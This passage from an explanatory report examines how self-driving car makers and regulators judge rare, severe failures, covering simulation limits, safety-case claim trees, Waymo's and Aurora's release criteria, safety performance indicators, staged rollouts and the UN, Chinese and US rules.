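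Even a very good simulator would not greatly reduce the number of real encounters needed. If it reproduced 80% of real collisions, and 80% of its simulated collisions matched real ones, the correlation between simulated and real outcomes would be about 0.8, and the variance of the estimated collision rate would fall by 64%. Estimating the rate to within 10% would then take about 900,000 real encounters instead of 2.5 million.

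Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers averages, not the extremes that matter most for safety. Even if engineers pair tests on a measure that varies in every run, such as the closest distance to a pedestrian, a simulator can predict the average distance well and still miss the one approach in 25,000 that ends in a collision.

Staging the most dangerous encounters is more promising. If the car hits the child in 4% of very short-range encounters, 500 staged encounters would produce about 20 collisions, enough for a useful comparison with the simulator. But these tests can correct the simulator only for dangers engineers already know about.

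### Main evidence or a way to find faults

Supporters of simulation as main evidence can point out that physical tests are imperfect models too, since they use dummies on moving platforms in place of children and empty tracks in place of streets. The UN rules apply credibility requirements to track and road tests as well as to simulation, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. No company can stage 75,000 dangerous encounters for every scenario and repeat them after each update, so rejecting simulated failure rates may leave no failure rates at all before deployment.

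The argument for using simulation only to find faults is that a false alarm does much less harm than a false sense of safety. Engineers can try to reproduce a simulated crash on a track, and they lose a few days if it was a false alarm. A run without a crash leaves them nothing to reproduce, so a fault the simulation missed may go unnoticed and kill someone. This is a good reason to treat simulated failures as more informative than simulated successes. Simulation still can't be relied on to find every fault, since eight simulated runs on the hard layout revealed none of the modular system's problems.

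The weight given to a simulated rate should depend on the kind of failure. Simulation can reasonably be the main evidence for a planner that has correct object positions, in traffic that engineers have measured and within the speeds and surfaces they have validated. For perception, the evidence should come mostly from real sensor data, recorded or staged. This still requires a lot of testing. If simulation supports a rate of 10⁻⁵ for planning failures, perception may cause at most 3 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per encounter, and engineers need 100,000 real encounters without a dangerous perception error to show that it meets that limit.

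Independent checks would help, but regulators may rely on the same simulators as manufacturers. In a proposed explanation of the UN rules, the European Commission's *ADS* (2026) would let assessors use virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's results, as long as the tests are within the simulator's capability. SAE's *ADS* (2026) proposes that confirmatory tests verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing. An assessor who runs new scenarios in the manufacturer's simulator can catch selective or careless testing. But if the simulator draws pedestrians too clearly, the assessor's results will be wrong for the same reason as the manufacturer's.

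## Building the safety case and deciding to deploy

A safety case combines a company's evidence into one argument that a new car is safe enough to release. The evidence may include failure rates from simulation, tests on real encounters, coverage figures and the crash record of earlier software, each of which supports only part of that claim. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, describe the usual form of a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Claims can have defeaters, which *Defeater Cards* (2026) defines as conditions, assumptions or gaps in the evidence that challenge them.

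### A claim tree for the child behind the van

Suppose the main claim is that the car's risk to people who step out from behind parked vehicles stays within its share of the budget. With a fifth of the total of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour in reserve for unlisted scenarios, the limit is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per encounter. Six claims support the main one:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
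| 1. The limit of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ is strict enough | Driving data and injury statistics | One encounter per 1,000 hours; 5% of collisions kill | The cars will work near more schools than the data include |
| 2. With correct object positions, the planner and brakes cause at most 1 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per encounter | Weighted simulation, track tests of braking | Simulated children move like real ones | Real children start running later |
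| 3. Perception errors cause at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 136,000 real encounters without a dangerous error | The encounters are independent and typical | Few of the children wore yellow |
| 4. The tests cover the variations that matter | Coverage of distance, speed, light and clothing | The catalogue has the right descriptors | The detector fails on something nobody described |
| 5. Unlisted scenarios cause at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour | How often new types appear, and how the car handles types kept out of development | Those types are as hard as the unknown ones | The unknown ones are harder |
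| 6. If another claim is false, the company will find out and act in time | Monitoring, staged release, power to suspend service | Near misses come before injuries | A failure gives no warning |

To address the defeater about yellow clothing, engineers search the recordings and find 40 children in yellow, all of whom the car detected in time. By the zero-failure rule, this shows only that the detector fails on fewer than 7.5% of such children. If one child in 1,000 wears yellow, these failures could still cause up to 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per encounter, more than three times the limit in claim 3. About 1,400 staged encounters with dummies in yellow, all successful, would reduce that maximum to a tenth of the limit. The makers could also have the car pass parked vans more slowly, or record the doubt as unresolved.

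Claim 5 is the hardest to support. Suppose the car has ten encounters an hour and one in 5,000 is of a type missing from the catalogue, so it meets a new type every 500 hours. To stay within the reserve, it can kill someone in at most one in 100,000 of these encounters. If 5% of collisions are fatal, it can collide in at most one in 5,000 of them. Showing this directly would take 15,000 encounters with new types, or 7.5 million hours of driving. No company has that evidence before its first release, so claim 5 depends heavily on claim 6.

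If the makers are 95% confident in each of the first five claims, their confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75%.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

The most detailed published account of a release decision comes from Waymo. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that the company reviews before it approves new software, a new area or a new vehicle:

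| Criterion | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Whether engineers have analysed faults, functional insufficiencies and misuse, and reduced the risks that exceed a target |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test, and the risk from those that have not |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Results against a reference driver when someone else starts the conflict |
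| 5. Predicted collision risk | Predicted collisions per million miles at each severity, against human rates |
| 6. Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| 7. Rules of the road | Scores in groups of scenarios, and rates of breaking priority rules |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | All results that involve pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
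| 9. High severity | Coverage of, and performance in, scenarios that could badly injure someone |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have judged each bug by its worst plausible harm and dealt with it |
| 11. Risk management | Whether risks above "very low" have approved plans and meet their deadlines |
| 12. Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers on the road and suspend service |

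The list draws on all four views of how to set a safety target. Criterion 1 starts from listed failures, criterion 4 uses a competent driver as the benchmark, criterion 5 compares crash rates, and criteria 9 and 12 allow for unlisted dangers.

Criterion 9 is the most directly relevant to rare, severe failures. Reviewers first check whether the tests cover the reasonably foreseeable scenarios with a high potential for injury. They then judge how well the company is reducing the number of unknown ones, for example from how often new ones turn up. Finally, they look at how the car performs in these scenarios, including whether it collides and whether it helped cause the conflict.

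The judgement about unknown scenarios is qualitative, but engineers could use the discovery rate to estimate how many new ones the fleet will encounter. If they found two new high-injury scenarios in the last million miles, they will probably find about two more in the next million, and a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would probably encounter about eight in its first week. The car may handle most of them well. The rate also depends on how broadly the engineers define a scenario.

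Waymo ranks the gaps it finds in high-injury scenarios by how common the scenarios are. The published text gives the cut-off only as "X%" and omits the other targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which metrics can combine residual risk. They also believe it is not yet possible to add all the risks into one figure, so Waymo's senior staff use judgement to weigh the results for the twelve criteria. No criterion formally outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

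Waymo's refusal to add up the risks is defensible, but withholding its targets is harder to defend. Outsiders can see that the company asks sensible questions, but they can't tell which answers would have led it to stop a release.

### Aurora and Volkswagen

Waymo's safety case mainly argues that this release process is sound. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, starts from a claim about the vehicles themselves. Aurora (2023) publishes the top four levels of its claim tree, beginning with "Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Under this are five claims:

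1. Proficient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
2. Fail-safe: it is acceptably safe when something breaks.
3. Continuously improving: the company evaluates and resolves every potential safety issue it identifies that poses an unreasonable risk.
4. Resilient: the vehicle is acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
5. Trustworthy: the company itself deserves trust.

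Aurora says the full tree has hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence. For each major milestone, the company picks the claims that apply and gathers evidence such as test results, audits and peer reviews. Aurora's reasoning is easier to follow than Waymo's, but Aurora reveals less about its tests. It also doesn't specify in any of the five claims how safe "acceptably safe" is.

Ratiu and two of his three co-authors work at companies in the Volkswagen group. Their paper, which is research rather than company policy, addresses how to notice that a safety case is no longer true, a problem that Waymo and Aurora both face.

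### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

UL 4600, the voluntary US standard, specifies what a safety case must address but lets makers choose the tests. For example, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that makers who claim acceptable perception must report the rates of missed objects and false detections but can add other metrics.

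UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, each of which ties a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. The standard does not accept these alone, so a safety case also needs leading indicators, such as near misses or unexpected emergency stops, which are meant to give warning before anyone gets hurt.

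The van scenario shows why. Assume that near misses are 20 times as common as collisions. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night for six weeks covers about a million hours and has 1,000 of these encounters. The engineers set an alarm at three near misses:

| | Car at the limit of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | Car ten times worse |
|---|---|---|
| Expected collisions | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Expected near misses | 0.6 | 6.4 |
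| Chance of at least one collision | 3% | 27% |
| Chance of at least three near misses | 3% | 95% |

The near misses would almost certainly show which car is worse, while the collisions probably would not. But the ratio of 20 to 1 also needs evidence. If a detector always misses children in yellow, the car doesn't brake for them, even late, so it records nothing unusual until it hits someone.

Early evidence on leading indicators is mixed. The European Commission tested two simple indicators on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, and time to collision would do so about 83% of the time. Both indicators are useful, but most of their alarms would still be false because normal driving is so much more common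 than crashes.

When an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim it monitors is false, but a claim can also be false when its indicator has not crossed its threshold. Ratiu and colleagues list eleven ways the whole approach could fail, including a response that comes too late. They propose monitoring the indicators too. If a serious incident occurs without warning from any lower-level indicator, the company knows its set of indicators has a gap.

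### Deploying before the evidence is complete

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner proposed a way to decide under this uncertainty. A positive trust balance requires good reason to expect acceptable safety, based on rigorous engineering and as much testing as is practicable, rather than proof that the car is safer than human drivers. The company must also use feedback from the road to reduce the remaining uncertainty, and have a safety culture strong enough to ensure it acts on that feedback.

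One example is a company with 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded driving to feed the simulator, and 10 million miles of road tests. A kind of event that happens on average once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. If there are 50 such kinds, about 18 are missing, and the fleet will meet one of them about every 5.4 million miles.

An objection to this approach is that the public bears the risk while the company learns. Koopman and Wagner reject setting a low initial standard in the expectation that later updates will fix the bugs, and they also reject waiting for several fatal crashes before acting. Still, a company that wants to launch can easily persuade itself that its expectations are reasonable. The approach is much more convincing when the company also limits the harm that could result if those expectations are wrong.

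Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo can leave new conditions, such as denser fog, out of the ODD, release new software to part of the fleet first, and cap the mileage in each city. A city with less predictable weather may get a smaller share of the miles.

Suppose new software contains an unknown failure that seriously injures someone once per 2 million miles and causes a near miss once per 100,000. The whole fleet drives 4 million miles a week:

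| Stage | Miles on the new software | Serious injuries expected | Near misses expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, 1% of the fleet | 40,000 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Weeks 2 and 3, 10% of the fleet | 800,000 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Each later week, whole fleet | 4 million | 2 | 40 |

The first near miss comes after 100,000 miles on average. If the company then needs a week to understand the problem and withdraw the software, and does not expand the release in the meantime, the cars drive at most another 400,000 miles. The expected harm is then about 0.25 serious injuries, compared with about 2 if the whole fleet had received the software at once.

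Staging provides much less protection against rarer failures. If a failure seriously injures someone once per 50 million miles and near misses are again 20 times as common, there is about a 70% chance that no near miss occurs in the first three weeks. A mileage cap still helps, because the expected number of serious injuries from this failure over the fleet's next 10 million miles is only 0.2. But expected injuries add up across failures, and 20 such failures would bring the total to four over the same distance.

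### What survives a software update

GlobalAutoRegs summarises a UN working document under which a retrained model counts as a new version of the system, which the maker must validate and have assessed again. Some of the old evidence remains useful:

| Evidence | Value after an update |
|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue and exposure | Mostly intact if the ODD is the same, though a car that drives differently meets different situations |
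| Recorded sensor data | Intact as test material for the new perception model |
| Validation of the simulator | Intact if the vehicle, sensors and computer are the same |
| Results of scenario tests | Out of date until engineers rerun the tests |
| Crash record | Good evidence about the development process, weaker evidence about the new software |

Waymo uses data from earlier releases where the data are still relevant to the new release's behavior. UL 4600 requires makers to link indicator data to the version that produced them, and to consider whether an update needs new indicators.

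Engineers can also run the old and new software on the same recorded encounters and study the differences. Suppose the new perception model does no worse in any of 100,000 recordings of people stepping out from behind vehicles. Under the zero-failure rule, it could still introduce up to 3 new dangerous errors per 100,000 encounters. That is almost all of the scenario's limit of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, before counting any failures the old software already had, so even a perfect comparison leaves considerable doubt about the update.

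### What regulators require

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country in that group decides whether to adopt it (Inside Global Tech, 2026). Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Countries have six months from 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest.

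Both sets of rules require a safety case, an audited safety management system, and monitoring and reporting after release. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, finds no quantitative performance requirements in the draft template. A typical provision is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Authorities can demand demonstrations or extra tests if the maker's evidence doesn't convince them.

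This leaves much for the assessor to decide. In September, Britain found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has proposed looking at whether end-to-end systems need their own rules, because investigators may struggle to reproduce the systems' behaviour or find the cause of a crash.

China has gone further on testing. Its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. It requires systems to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver and sets requirements for particular driving scenarios. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three layers of checks: a review of the company, an audit of its safety dossier, and tests by a third party. Xiao and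 Ge (2026) report in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* that the dossier has its own 17-page appendix. According to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), the third-party tests take place on closed courses, on roads and in simulation, and follow three companion standards.

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems as of May 2026. US vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. As Sidley points out, a safety case fits this system poorly, since "free from unreasonable risk" is not a test a car can pass or fail. NHTSA asked for comments on the UN template in January, but it is now preparing voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, road works and remote assistance. Comments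 are open until July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace state rules with a federal framework.

| | Numbers | Tests | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | No quantitative performance limits in the draft template | By the maker in simulation, on tracks and on roads; authorities can add more | Safety case |
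| GB 44721-2026 | A competent, attentive driver as the benchmark, with requirements for particular scenarios | By the maker, then by a third party | Safety dossier |
| United States | No federal rule yet | No federal rule yet | Possible chapter in voluntary guidance |

### Whether the argument can follow the decision

A company that has already announced a launch date can write its safety case to justify that date, because it chooses the claims, limits and evidence and can leave out defeaters it cannot answer. *Defeater Cards* warns that poor records of how engineers identify and resolve defeaters make it possible to game audits and project false confidence.

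Waymo's safeguards are partly convincing. A team separate from the people who run the release process writes the safety case, the experts responsible for each method check it, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Waymo also sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them after a bad result. However, all these people work for Waymo, and the same Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. Review by an approval authority, as under the UN and Chinese rules, is more independent, provided the authority has staff who can understand the material they review.

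Confirmatory tests are good at catching false evidence but poor at confirming a failure rate. If a tenth of a maker's test records are wrong, an assessor who repeats 50 of the tests, chosen at random, has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error. But if the assessor stages 200 encounters with a child behind a van, a car whose failure rate is 100 times the limit of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter has a 53% chance of passing them all.

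In-service reporting can test a safety case's conclusion if the company has committed to a number. The UN rules require manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences. Suppose a safety case claims at most one serious injury per 20 million miles, and the fleet has six in its first 40 million. If the claim were true, six or more would occur less than 2% of the time, so the regulator would have strong grounds to reject it, even if the original argument was persuasive. The mileage caps matter because people have been hurt by the time this evidence exists. Outsiders can't run this check if the company publishes only that its system is "acceptably safe".
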